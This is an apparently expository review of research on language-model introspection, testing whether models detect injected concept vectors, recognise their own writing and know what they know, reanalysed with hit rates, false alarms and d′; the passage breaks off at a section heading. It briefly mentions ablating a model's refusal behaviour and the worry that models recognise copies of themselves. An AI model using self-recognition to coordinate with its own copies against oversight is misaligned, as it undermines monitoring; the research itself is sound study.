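In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey described the ability to detect injected concepts as "highly unreliable and context-dependent". The prompt is part of that context. Adding a few paragraphs of background information to it raised one Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%.

Rewording the question can lower the model's threshold for saying "yes", whether or not anything has happened to it, or it can make the answer depend more closely on the state being tested. Either change can raise the hit rate, so researchers also need the false-alarm rate to distinguish them. Suppose a model detects 20% of injections and raises a false alarm on 5% of the trials without one, which gives a d′ of 0.8. After the question is reworded, the hit rate rises to 50%. If false alarms rise to 21%, d′ is still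 0.8 and the model has only become readier to say "yes". If false alarms stay at 5%, d′ has doubled to 1.6.

### Adding background to the prompt

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested 24 wordings on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an openly available model. They injected a concept vector while the model processed the first user message and a short reply they had written for it. They then removed the vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. A model stores intermediate results for each token it reads and uses them to process later tokens. The text was the same with and without an injection, so any difference between the answers had to come from these stored results.

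They also started the answer with "The answer is" and recorded the probability that the next word would be "yes". This reveals shifts of a tenth of a percentage point, which would take thousands of sampled answers to measure. The hit and false-alarm rates below are averages of these probabilities.

The 24 prompts combined four descriptions of the intervention with six kinds of background. One description was accurate, and one falsely said that the researcher had fine-tuned the model's weights. A vague one asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, and a poetic one asked whether anything was echoing. The most important background was a document arguing that models can introspect, which explained how later tokens can draw on earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The others were no background, Latin filler of the same length, a poetic text about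 attention, a cheerful text about gardening and a short history of introspection in psychology.

*Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, the post by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues about their first version, gives both rates for four of the backgrounds, combined with the accurate description. The last two columns are calculated from those rates using the formulas for d′ and c.

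| Background | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Latin filler | 0.8% | 4.8% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Document on introspection | 0.8% | 39.9% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Poetic text | 46.9% | 30.2% | −0.4 | 0.3 |

The two middle rows are the most informative. They have the same false-alarm rate, but the hit rate is eight times as high with the document. Moving the threshold alone can't produce this difference, because for any given pair of evidence curves, each false-alarm rate corresponds to only one hit rate. The document must have made the answer depend more on the injection.

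The background was part of the first message, so a longer background also meant more text carrying the injection. The filler was needed to control for this. The filler, meaningless Latin, was enough on its own to raise the hit rate from 0.3% to 4.8%.

The poetic text mostly lowered the model's threshold for saying "yes". Detection on trials with an injection rose from 0.3% to 30.2%, but the model said "yes" even more often on trials without one. A researcher who looked only at trials with an injection would miss these false positives.

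The same document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B. The model's balanced accuracy fell from 75.2% without any background to 37.9% with the document, and its false-alarm rate reached 97%. These figures imply a hit rate of about 73% and a d′ of about −1.3, so the model's answers still depended on the injection, but in the wrong direction.

In Qwen2.5-72B, the content of the background mattered much less. With the accurate description, balanced accuracy was 55% without a background and 79% to 94% with any of the five background texts, including the filler. A test that used only a bare question could easily have missed the detection effect, which may explain a disagreement about this model. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that current evidence does not establish metacognitive monitoring in language models, and according to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues,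 Qwen2.5-72B did not show the effect in their setup.

### Does the information have to be true?

The abstract of *Latent Introspection* in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML attributed the improvement to "accurate information about AI introspection mechanisms". The November 2026 revision instead describes a document arguing that introspection is possible, which fits the results better. Given this document, Qwen-32B had a balanced accuracy of 70% with the accurate description and 84% with the false story about fine-tuning. With the vague question, which mentions no mechanism, its balanced accuracy was 68% without any background and highest, at 84%, with the Latin filler.

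Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that mentioning manipulation of a model's internals may trigger a trained habit of denying internal states. The vague question might avoid triggering this habit, but it is also easier to answer without introspection. If the concept "music" is still affecting the model's processing, music may be salient, and the model can truthfully say so without registering that anyone put it there. The researchers acknowledge this. A given score on the vague question is therefore weaker evidence of introspection than the same score on the original question.

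### Control questions and concept identification

To check whether the injections made "yes" more likely regardless of the question, the researchers asked 34 unrelated questions after the injections. With the accurate description, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with a clear answer, and by at most 8 points on matters of opinion or definition, such as whether a calzone is a pizza. It changed by up to 25.8 points on questions that invite a common mistake, such as whether snakes have eyelids. On the detection question, it changed by 39.1 points with the document on introspection, but with several other backgrounds it changed less than on the questions that invite a common mistake.

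The stable answers to the factual questions are weaker evidence than they seem, for the reason Sridharan gave about Lindsey's controls. With the document, the injection moved the answer to the detection question 4.4 logits towards "yes", and a shift of that size could leave the answer unchanged on a question that the model answers with a firm "no".

Other results are stronger evidence against a general push towards "yes". Random vectors of the same size raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 points across 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 points for the concept vectors. With the poetic text, the probability of "yes" started near 50% and injections lowered it. A general push towards "yes" would have raised it, and a flattening of the model's preferences would have left it near 50%.

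The researchers also asked the model which concept they had injected, giving it a shuffled, numbered list of nine. They scored the answers by mutual information, which measures how much the model's choice reduces uncertainty about the injected concept. Each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so perfect identification would score 3.17 bits. Any rule that ignores the injection would score zero. With the accurate description, the score rose from 0.61 bits without a background to 1.05 with the document, which is like narrowing nine possibilities to about four instead of about six. The ICML abstract gives almost the same figures, 0.62 and 1.05.

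These averages hide large differences between concepts. With the document, the model gave "programming" a probability of 99.7% when that was the injected concept, but also about 36% when another concept was injected. For "truth", the figures were 95.6% and about 24%. The model almost never identified "cats" or "bread". Across all nine concepts, it gave the correct option an average probability of about 30%, compared with 11% by chance. Its answers therefore reflect both the injected concept and a strong preference for "programming" and "truth".

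The list was shuffled, so a vector that only made the word "music" more likely would not lead the model to the right number. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Lederman and Mahowald's point that a trace of the vector can affect the answer without the model recognising it as a thought. In the revised version, they claim only that the model can report an intervention and something about its content, and they say that none of their results requires second-order monitoring.

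vgel and colleagues also report that prompts with higher "sensitivity" produced better identification, with a correlation of 0.68, and suggest that a common capacity underlies both. But sensitivity in that comparison is the hit rate, regardless of false alarms, so a prompt that makes the model say "yes" to everything scores highly. In the revised version, identification was best with a prompt that left yes/no detection at chance, and the correlation was not significant for either of the two larger models. The evidence for a common capacity is therefore much weaker than the 0.68 correlation suggests.

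Much of the signal never reaches the output. The researchers injected at layers 21 to 42 of 64 and then read the model's provisional answer at each layer. The difference between trials with and without an injection appeared around layer 48 and peaked between layers 58 and 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% with the best prompts. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The identification scores also come from layer 62, not the model's final output.

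The researchers suggest three explanations but did not test them. Post-training may have taught the model to deny unusual abilities, pretraining text may rarely depict an AI with this ability, or the model may default to "no" on unfamiliar questions. Whatever the cause, a test of the outputs alone would miss information the model holds internally.

### Training a model to say no

Macar and colleagues investigated the first explanation in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, mainly using Gemma 3 27B. The base model claimed to detect a thought on 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with an injection and on 42.3% of trials without one, so its d′ was about zero. The post-trained assistant version detected 10.8% of injections at a fairly weak injection strength, with no false alarms. Post-training made the model claim detection much less often, but it also made those claims depend on whether a thought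 had been injected.

The researchers found a similar change in OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released versions from several stages of training. After the model had learned to imitate example answers, its false-alarm rate was still 11.5 points higher than its hit rate. After the next stage, in which it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, its false-alarm rate was close to zero and its hit rate was 9.8 points higher.

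In Gemma, the default "no" comes partly from a group of internal features that promote negative answers. An injection activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which together suppress this group and let the model say "yes". When the researchers held the group at its normal level during injections, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. This experiment used a stronger injection than the one that gave 10.8%.

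Post-training also teaches models to refuse certain requests. Macar and colleagues suspected that this habit extends to denying internal states, so they weakened it inside the model. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%, which raised balanced accuracy from 55% to 78%. They conclude that ordinary prompts reveal only part of the model's ability.

After the researchers weakened the model's refusals, d′ was 1.8. The earlier value depends on the number of trials without an injection, because none of them produced a false alarm. With 100 such trials, the usual correction gives a d′ of about 1.3, and with 1,000 it gives about 2.05. If the model's true false-alarm rate before the change was about one in 850, d′ stayed the same and weakening the refusals only made the threshold less strict. That would still support the researchers' conclusion, because the model would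 already have had the ability but used an overly cautious threshold. But it would not show that the model had become better at telling trials with an injection from trials without one.

A trained denial can also be a stock reply rather than the result of a strict threshold for reporting a detection. Under the grading instructions, "I do not have thoughts or mental states, so I cannot detect injected thoughts" counts as a failure to detect. The same reply counts as correct on a trial without an injection, so stock denials also keep the false-alarm rate low.

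Stock denials can also distort d′. Suppose a model gives a stock denial on 80% of trials. On the rest, it detects half of the injections and has false alarms on 5% of trials without an injection. Its overall hit rate is then 10% and its false alarm rate is 1%, for a d′ of 1.0. Removing the denials raises both rates fivefold, to 50% and 5%, and d′ to 1.6, although the model is no better at the task when it attempts it. In Qwen-32B, the document on introspection multiplied hits by about 130 but false alarms by only four, so it must have done more than prevent stock denials.

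Weakening a model's denials can also change its answers on other subjects. Keeling (2026) reports in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* that safety training makes models less likely to attribute minds to animals and natural objects as well as to themselves. Reversing this effect also changed the models' answers to surveys about religion, moral values and well-being. A model with weaker denials may therefore say "yes" to many claims about minds, and an injection may add to that tendency. Macar and colleagues recommend checking such models with questions about other unusual claims.

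### Can a leading prompt create an ability?

A model may fail with a neutral prompt because the prompt does not bring out an ability it has, or succeed with a leading prompt only by repeating what the prompt suggested. Both happen in these experiments, and the false-alarm rate helps tell them apart.

When the text is identical on every trial, a suggestion in the prompt can make a model say "yes" more often, but it can't by itself help the model distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. With the document on introspection, Llama 3.3 70B claimed to detect a thought on 97% of trials without an injection, so the prompt was producing false reports. Qwen-32B did so on only 0.8% of these trials, so suggestion can explain very few of its correct detections.

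It's also hard to say which prompt is neutral. In the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the accurate description states that "A concept has been injected into this message", whether or not this is true, even when the prompt includes no background. This wording is leading, but Qwen-32B still answered "no" almost every time until the researchers added more text.

Hints don't always help. Macar and colleagues tried seven prompts on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B. In both models, a prompt that described injected thoughts as strong associations or as something on the tip of the tongue produced more false alarms and fewer hits than the original prompt. So did a prompt that didn't mention injections and only asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. By contrast, a prompt that urged caution and understated the share of trials with an injection still produced moderate detection without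 false alarms. Gemma also made false claims when the experiment was framed as a story or a conversation between characters called Alice and Bob, but not when the researchers removed the speaker labels or swapped the roles.

A leading prompt might still affect how a model describes a real difference. An injection could make the text seem odd or one topic unusually prominent, and the document could supply the phrase "injected thought" as a label for this. The model would then have a high d′ without recognising the injection as the cause. Singh and colleagues found that models could not reliably tell changes to their internal states from changes to the input. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test whether the signal in their experiment can distinguish the two kinds of change.

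*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 4 December 2026) reviews a year of concept-injection research. Shiller reran existing experiments on a wide range of models, examined how accurate answers relate to denials that stem from a model's identity as an AI, and tested how much explanations other than introspection could account for. Shiller calls the current results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection, which generally undermines the case for it. Shiller considers the most plausible candidates for real introspection to be models that only their developers can examine internally, and says it is up to researchers with that access to show that these models are different.

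That conclusion depends partly on where the burden of proof lies. Shiller assumes that we should not take for granted that current training is likely to produce introspection. Someone who does expect training to produce it could read the same mixed results as signs of an ability that many prompts fail to bring out. The results from Qwen-32B show that a negative result with one prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. But a researcher can always suggest that some untried prompt would work, and each additional prompt makes it more likely that one will succeed by luck.

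### Choosing the best of many prompts

If a researcher tests a model that is purely guessing with 24 different prompts, on 200 balanced trials each, the best prompt will score about 57% on average. There is a 46% chance that at least one prompt will score above the usual range for guessing, which ends at about 57%. A researcher who reports only that prompt could mistake luck for an ability. Larger tests reduce this problem. With 2,000 trials per prompt, the best score would average about 52%.

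Luck of this kind explains little in the study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who read probabilities directly and averaged them over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector. Their best results may still depend on the particular model, concepts and texts. The first version of the study used 16 prompts, and the best one yielded 1.36 bits of information about the injected concept. The revision added two backgrounds, and one of them, the history of introspection in psychology, raised the best score to 1.66 bits. Adding prompts can raise the maximum but never lower it, so the range across all 24 prompts, 0.52 to 1.66 bits, is more informative than the maximum alone.

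Researchers make similar choices about other parts of an experiment. vgel and colleagues say they picked the nine concepts partly because the model detected them well, so 39.9% may be too high for concepts in general. They did not optimise the list for identification and regard the identification scores as lower bounds. Macar and colleagues chose the layer and injection strength that gave Gemma its highest rate of detecting and naming concepts.

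The usual remedy is to make such choices on one set of data and measure the result on another. Macar and colleagues did this when they trained a small addition to Gemma on 400 concepts to improve its reports, then tested it on 100 others. Detection of the new concepts rose by 74.7 points, still without false alarms, so the model had not simply memorised the training concepts. But the question stayed the same, so the test does not show whether the improvement would hold with a different wording.

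A claim about wording needs to be tested on held-out prompts, meaning prompts that played no part in choosing the winner. Neither team did this. Researchers could pick a promising type of prompt, such as an explanation of how a model could access its earlier states, and have people who had not seen the results write several new prompts of that type. They would then test all the prompts on new concepts and report the hit and false-alarm rates for each. If most of the new prompts worked, the improvement would probably come from the explanation itself. If only the original worked, the effect would be specific to that text.

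## Can models recognise their own writing, and why did studies disagree?

Self-recognition should be easier to test than introspection, because the experimenter knows who wrote each text. Some models pick out their own writing more often than chance. But the size of the effect depends on whether the model sees one text or two, how many of the texts are its own, and who wrote the others. Models also tend to pick the text they rate highest as their own. This can look like self-recognition in a strong model and lower a weak model's accuracy below chance.

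### Three results from 2024

The positive result by Panickssery and colleagues, 73.5% for GPT-4, came from pairs of news summaries. All three models distinguished their own summaries most easily from human ones, and Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When shown one summary at a time, only GPT-4 could tell authors apart to any useful degree, and it very rarely claimed any text, including its own. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to claim everything.

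*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence of general or consistent self-recognition. The researchers asked ten models to write "security questions" whose answers would help a model tell itself from others. All the models then answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and the researchers removed answers that named a model or its developer. Finally, each model had to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

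Some models picked out their own answers more often than chance and others less often, with stronger models generally scoring higher. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. The results were similar when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred. The researchers concluded that models look for the "best" answer, whoever wrote it.

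If Opus and GPT-3.5 had the same taste and always followed it, those two percentages would add up to 100, because an answer by Opus that won with one judge would also win with the other. They add up to 118, so shared taste can't explain everything. Stock phrases may explain some of the rest. Opus often opened with a soft refusal, and Llama 3 70B with a compliment on the question. When the researchers limited answers to 100 words, the ten models averaged 56.9% accuracy on answers with such a preamble. On answers with neither a preamble nor a refusal, they averaged 50.5%, almost exactly the 50% expected if they all had the same taste.

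Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that length can be another cue. When shown pairs of texts, this small chat model told its own writing from human writing in all four datasets, and from other models' writing in three. But it was using length to decide, and its texts were usually longer than the human ones. After the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, it could barely tell its texts from those of other chat models, if at all. It could still tell them from human writing, mostly less accurately than before, but more accurately in the one dataset where the human texts had been longer.

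Length can be a legitimate cue in these tests. Both the base and chat versions of the model produced longer texts, but the base version treated length as a sign that someone else was the author. The chat version correctly treated it as a sign of its own writing, which may mean it had learned something true about its output. Testing whether a model recognises style requires texts of equal length. If the worry is that a model will recognise copies of itself in practice, however, the test should keep differences in length, because the model will have that cue there too.

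Ackerman and Panickssery also showed the model one text at a time. It scored between 52.3% and 65.8%, above chance in three of the four datasets, while the base model stayed close to 50%. They counted a success whenever the model gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the other author's. This cancels out any general tendency to answer "no", so the scores are closer to an AUROC than to ordinary yes/no accuracy.

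### What falling below 90% shows

Bai and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, in response to 20 prompts for essays, explanations and creative writing. Each model then answered yes or no to whether it had written each of all 2,000 texts. Mean accuracy fell from 82.1% on the short texts to 72.3% on the long ones, both significantly below the 90% that a model would score by always answering "no".

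A model can score below that baseline and still have some ability to recognise its own writing. Suppose it says "yes" to 60% of its own texts and 20% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 texts are its own, it classifies 60 of those and 720 of the other 900 correctly, so its accuracy is 78%. But its balanced accuracy is 70% and its d′ is about 1.1, higher than the 0.89 implied by GPT-4's score on pairs.

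The prompt did not include the share of texts that the model had written, so the model could not infer that "yes" was rarely right. In a second version, Bai and colleagues listed the ten possible authors, so a model could have inferred that it had written about one in ten of the texts, but accuracy barely improved.

Balanced accuracy would show how well the models recognised their own writing, but the paper gives each model's accuracy, share of "yes" answers and F1 score (explained below) only in charts, without the underlying counts. The published figures still narrow the possible range of balanced accuracy. The mean accuracy of 82.1% alone would allow a mean balanced accuracy anywhere from 46% to 90%. Every model also had an F1 score below 30%, which lowers the upper limit to 63%. For the long texts, the same calculation gives a range of 40% to 67%.

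These ranges are consistent with either no ability or a modest one. An observer that distinguished texts as well as GPT-4 did on pairs would score 67% on yes/no questions with a neutral threshold, and less with a cautious one. The results therefore show that the models' yes/no answers were unreliable, but they don't show that the models couldn't recognise their own writing.

The drop on longer texts is also weaker evidence than it looks. Bai and colleagues call it counterintuitive, since longer texts should offer more clues to style. The lowest score on the long texts, 11.4%, must belong to Gemini, the only model that mostly answered "yes". Its balanced accuracy on those texts was at most 50.8%. Gemini had mostly answered "no" on the short texts, where no model scored below 47.9%, so its switch to "yes" accounts for between 3.7 and 7.9 of the 9.8 points by which the mean score fell.

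DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed to have written a text. Bai and colleagues call this "self-denial", but they also describe these models' precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, as high. Random "yes" answers would be right only 10% of the time. If these models did much better than that, they had some ability to recognise their own texts and a very strict threshold for claiming them. GPT-5's reasoning on one text is consistent with this. It leaned towards "no" because claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". However, the models gave too few "yes" answers to estimate their precision well.

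### The chance value of F1

The F1 score combines precision with the hit rate, which in this context is also called recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a share p of the texts is the model's own, and the model answers "yes" for a randomly chosen share q of all texts. Its precision is p and its recall is q, so its F1 is 2pq/(p + q). When one text in ten is the model's own, the F1 expected by chance depends on q as follows.

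| Share of texts answered "yes" at random | F1 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 100% | 18% |

Bai and colleagues took an F1 score of 10% as the random level. They noted that GLM, Claude and Gemini reached higher F1 scores by claiming many texts they had not written, and the table shows why. The chance value is also lower for a cautious model. If a model says "yes" to only 2% of texts and has an F1 of 10%, the 10% baseline would class it as random, although its score is three times what guessing at that rate would give. F1 is therefore a poor way to compare models that say "yes" at very different rates.

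### Naming the author from a list

In the second task, Bai and colleagues gave each model a text and a list of the ten models, and asked which of them had written it. Accuracy was close to the 10% expected by chance. The paper's introduction gives 10.3% for the short texts and 10.9% for the long ones, but its results section swaps the two figures. The p-values in the appendix, 0.75 for the short texts and 0.34 for the long ones, match the introduction's version.

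Those p-values assume 1,000 predictions, although the paper reports 10,000 for each collection. If the 10,000 predictions were independent, 10.9% would be significantly above chance (p ≈ 0.003). But ten models judged each text, so the predictions were not independent and this p-value overstates the evidence. Either way, the models gave less than one more correct answer per hundred than expected by chance.

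This score is a poor measure of self-recognition, because other models wrote nine tenths of the texts. A model that recognised all of its own texts and guessed among the other nine names for the rest would score only 20%.

The task also requires a model to identify itself by name. GPT-5 sometimes rejected "gpt-5" as a fake name on the grounds that the model had not been released. When asked who they were, all the models except GLM named the right family every time, and GLM answered Claude half the time. Reputation also influenced the models' answers. On the long texts, 97.7% of answers named a GPT or Claude model, though models from those families wrote only 40% of the texts. The models' reasoning often associated good writing with those families.

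Only five models named themselves as the author of any short text, and only four did so for the long ones. A model that never gives its own name can't show recognition in this task, even if it can tell its own texts from others. GPT-4.1 always named itself, which guarantees a score of exactly 10% whether or not it can recognise its own writing.

### How much of the advantage of pairs is arithmetic?

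St. Amand and colleagues compared several test designs on the same models. They tested up to 21 models on answers to 250 prompts from four domains: summaries, everyday conversation, safety-related questions and coding. They presented every item twice, swapping the order of the texts or the meaning of the answer labels. In the single-text test, they told each model that half of the texts were its own and scored it by balanced accuracy.

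St. Amand and colleagues attribute the higher scores on pairs to the extra text and the chance to compare styles. The formulas in the first section predict how large the advantage of pairs should be if sensitivity stays the same. The table applies them to the study's estimated accuracies for a rival with the same Elo rating. These ratings come from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

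| Model | Pairs | Single texts, predicted from pairs | Single texts, estimated from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 23 model versions | 59.9% | 57.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 71.1% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 68.3% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 66.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 52.1% | 60.1% |

On average, about half of the 5.9-point gap needs no psychological explanation, and response bias could account for the rest. A model with the same sensitivity would score 54.0% if it said "yes" to 19% of its own texts and 11% of other texts, because balanced scoring doesn't correct for a strict threshold.

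The arithmetic explains much less for individual models, covering only 7 of the 27 points that Qwen lost. For bias to explain the rest, Qwen would have to give the same answer almost every time, for example by identifying about 3% of its own texts as its own and almost none of the others. The response rates in St. Amand and colleagues' released data could show whether it did. GPT-4.1 did better on single texts than on pairs, which neither the arithmetic nor bias in the single-text test can explain. Something in the pairs must have made it less likely to pick its own answers. It may have preferred other models' writing in a way that the Arena ratings don't capture.

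St. Amand and colleagues also varied where the text appeared. In one format, they put everything in a single user message. In the other, they presented the texts as the model's own earlier replies, as if someone had secretly edited them.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that a model may tell intended from unintended output by checking the text against its own earlier internal states. Self-recognition might work the same way, and the check seems most likely to help in the second format, where a text directly follows the request that produced it, in the place of the model's own reply. The reply format brought no general benefit on pairs with equally rated rivals, where mean accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 59.9% in user messages. But Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 72.2% to 79.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 54.2% to 69.1%, while Qwen fell from 78.4% to 71.9%.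 The Claude gains fit this explanation, which came from experiments on Claude models, but two models are too few to confirm it.

### Quality or authorship?

Davidson and colleagues found that models choose the "best" answer. These newer models do too, a tendency St. Amand and colleagues call the quality heuristic. In user-message pairs, a model's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points it was rated above its rival. Models were nearly always right against much weaker rivals but scored below chance against stronger ones. A model that was merely bad at recognising its own style would still score about 50%, so the lower scores suggest that models were choosing by quality.

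The researchers also asked models which of the two texts was better, using almost the same prompt. Models that often claimed their own text also tended to prefer it. R², the share of the variation in one measure that the other predicts, was between 0.61 and 0.89 depending on the domain. When models saw one text at a time, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.75. Part of that drop is expected, because scores bunched near chance leave little variation to predict.

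The high correlation in pairs could arise because a model claims a text that seems good, or because it prefers a text that seems familiar. Panickssery and colleagues argued for the second explanation, and training experiments by St. Amand and colleagues give it some support. After they trained three models to recognise their own text, the models also chose it as the better text more often, by a median of 25 percentage points in pairs. They also trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim a Qwen model's text as its own. As a judge, it then ranked Qwen's answers an average of 1.14 places higher. The scores below chance are therefore better evidence for the quality heuristic than the correlation is, because recognition can't produce them.

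Differences in quality do not fully explain the results. When the rival had the same rating, 21 of 23 model versions scored above 50% on pairs in user messages, and 17 of them had a 95% confidence interval entirely above 50%. In the reply format, all 12 models scored above 50%, nine of them clearly. The average of about 60% is modest but hard to attribute to chance.

The result may still not reflect recognition of style. An Elo rating summarises how much people like a model's answers in general, and two models with the same rating can differ greatly in coding or summarising. St. Amand and colleagues also did not control for length, which had produced much of Llama 3 8B's earlier success. When they compared only models within 20 Elo points of each other, too few pairs remained for firm conclusions, and many of those pairs came from the same developer.

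### Asking for a rating instead of a yes

If single-text tests fail partly because of strict thresholds, ratings on a scale should reveal more than yes/no answers. Leinonen and Denny (2026) tested this in *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic*. They collected student answers to four exercises from a first-year programming course and had GPT-4o answer the same exercises. They then asked a detector model whether any language model, not specifically the detector itself, had written each answer. The detector judged each answer ten times with a yes or no and ten times with a percentage.

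The table shows results for the answers GPT-4o wrote without being told to imitate a student, and for one set it wrote when told to do so. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures and use the same scale, since AUROC equals the accuracy an ideal observer would reach on pairs.

| Exercise | "Yes" to AI answers | "Yes" to student answers | Pair score implied by yes/no answers | AUROC of percentage ratings |
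|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective essay | 63.8% | 16.8% | 82% | 92% |
| Reflective essay, imitating a student | 20.6% | 16.8% | 54% | 73% |
| Code, first exercise | 5.3% | 1.2% | 67% | 74% |
| Code, second exercise | 42.1% | 2.8% | 89% | 85% |
| One-sentence answer | 30.4% | 66.7% | 25% | 42% |

On the first coding exercise, the detector output "yes" for only about one in twenty AI solutions, so its balanced accuracy was 52%. The ratings separated AI solutions from student solutions fairly well. The yes/no answers did too, after accounting for the strict threshold, since "yes" was more than four times as common for AI code as for student code. On the second exercise, the yes/no answers did slightly better than the ratings.

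The ratings had a clearer advantage on the reflective essays, especially when GPT-4o was imitating a student. Part of that advantage arose because Leinonen and Denny averaged ten ratings per answer before comparing them, which removes some of the noise. The ratings were also too high to take literally. Student answers averaged between 59.5% and 74.1%, depending on the exercise, so a teacher who treated anything above 50% as proof of cheating would accuse many innocent students.

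With both kinds of question, the detector failed on the one-sentence answers, rating the students' writing as more machine-like than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's texts were longer than the students' in all four exercises. Length may have helped the detector on the essays and the code, but a rule that labels longer texts as AI-written would have succeeded on the one-sentence answers too.

A model's activations can also distinguish its own texts from others' when its answers don't. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested three models with about 8 billion parameters on single texts and found mean accuracies of 39.4%, 48.7% and 48.8%. They then used labelled examples to learn how each model's activations differed between its own texts and others', and edited the activations to produce the matching answer. Accuracy rose to between 66.2% and 88.0%. They attribute the improvement to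 a latent awareness of authorship that is normally lost before it reaches the output.

A simpler explanation is that texts in different styles produce different activations in any model that reads them, and the labelled examples supplied the missing information about which style was the model's own. The original answers also sometimes contained information. Qwen3-8B scored 32.9% when the other texts came from ChatGPT. If the two classes were equal in size, it classified ChatGPT's texts as its own more often than the texts it had written, as the quality heuristic predicts for a small model compared with a stronger one.

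### Its own text or just AI text?

If all the other texts in a self-recognition test are by people, a model can pass by telling AI writing from human writing. Panickssery and colleagues found that models ruled out human summaries most easily. After Ackerman and Panickssery made the texts equal in length, most of the models' remaining success was in telling their own writing from human writing. They suggest that chat models may resemble one another because their training is similar.

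Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, separated the two abilities on a large scale. Fifteen models each wrote 1,000 texts. Each model then judged whether every one of these texts, along with 1,000 human texts, was written by a human or a machine. The oldest models labelled more than 80% of the AI texts as human. The next generation wrongly labelled 36.5% of the human texts as AI. The models from 2026 made few mistakes of either kind and were correct about 94% of the time.

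If models recognised their own writing, they should be especially good at flagging it as machine-written. Yuan and colleagues compared how well each model detected its own texts with how well it detected texts by other models of the same generation. After correction for multiple comparisons, four models did significantly better on their own texts and three did significantly worse. F1 differences ranged from 8 points better to 11 points worse. A model can therefore be very good at spotting AI writing without any special ability to spot its own, so success at telling its own texts from human ones is weak evidence of self-recognition.

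## How do unequal numbers of known and unknown questions distort self-knowledge scores?

In a self-recognition test, the experimenter decides how many of the texts are the model's own. Bai and colleagues chose one in ten, which gave every model the same 90% baseline. In a test that asks models whether they know the answer to a question, the positive cases are the questions a model gets right, so the base rate depends on the model's accuracy. Two models given the same questions can therefore face different baselines. A model that answers 90% of them correctly scores 90% by always claiming to know. One that answers 30% correctly scores 30% that way and 70% by always saying it doesn't know.

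### Asking each question twice

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked a model questions from TriviaQA, a collection of factual questions with short answers. For each question, they also asked the model in a new conversation whether it knew the answer, yes or no. The model couldn't see its earlier answer, so it couldn't just endorse what it had already written.

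The researchers call the share of questions on which the two replies agree "raw alignment", where a "yes" agrees with a right answer and a "no" with a wrong one. They also computed a second-order d′, which applies the usual formula to the model's judgements about its answers. A "yes" counts as a hit if the answer was right and as a false alarm if it was wrong. The table's hit rate, false-alarm rate and balanced accuracy are calculated from the published figures.

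| Model | Accuracy (= score for always "yes") | Raw alignment | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 90.7% | 97% | 88% | 54% | 0.68 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 95% | 77% | 59% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 81.9% | 84% | 52% | 66% | 0.95 |

All three models would have scored higher on raw alignment by always answering "yes" when asked whether they knew the answer. Gemini has the highest raw alignment and the lowest d′. It answered "yes" for 88% of the questions it got wrong, and its alignment is high mainly because it got few wrong. Claude has the lowest raw alignment and the highest d′, although its d′ is only 0.01 above GPT 5.2's, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

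The same problem can reverse a comparison between two sizes of one model. Qwen2.5 3B had slightly higher raw alignment than Qwen2.5 7B (62.7% versus 61.7%) but a lower d′ (0.29 versus 0.64). The smaller model answered only 36% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 64% on raw alignment by always saying "no". The larger model answered about half correctly, so it could not have scored much above 50% by always giving the same answer.

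Park and colleagues then trained several small models to make the two replies agree. In Qwen2.5 3B, raw alignment rose by only seven points, to 69.6%. Accuracy also rose, to 51%, which removed most of the advantage of always saying "no". Alignment went from two points below the best trivial strategy to 18 points above it, and the model's d′ rose to 1.02.

### What second-order d′ leaves in

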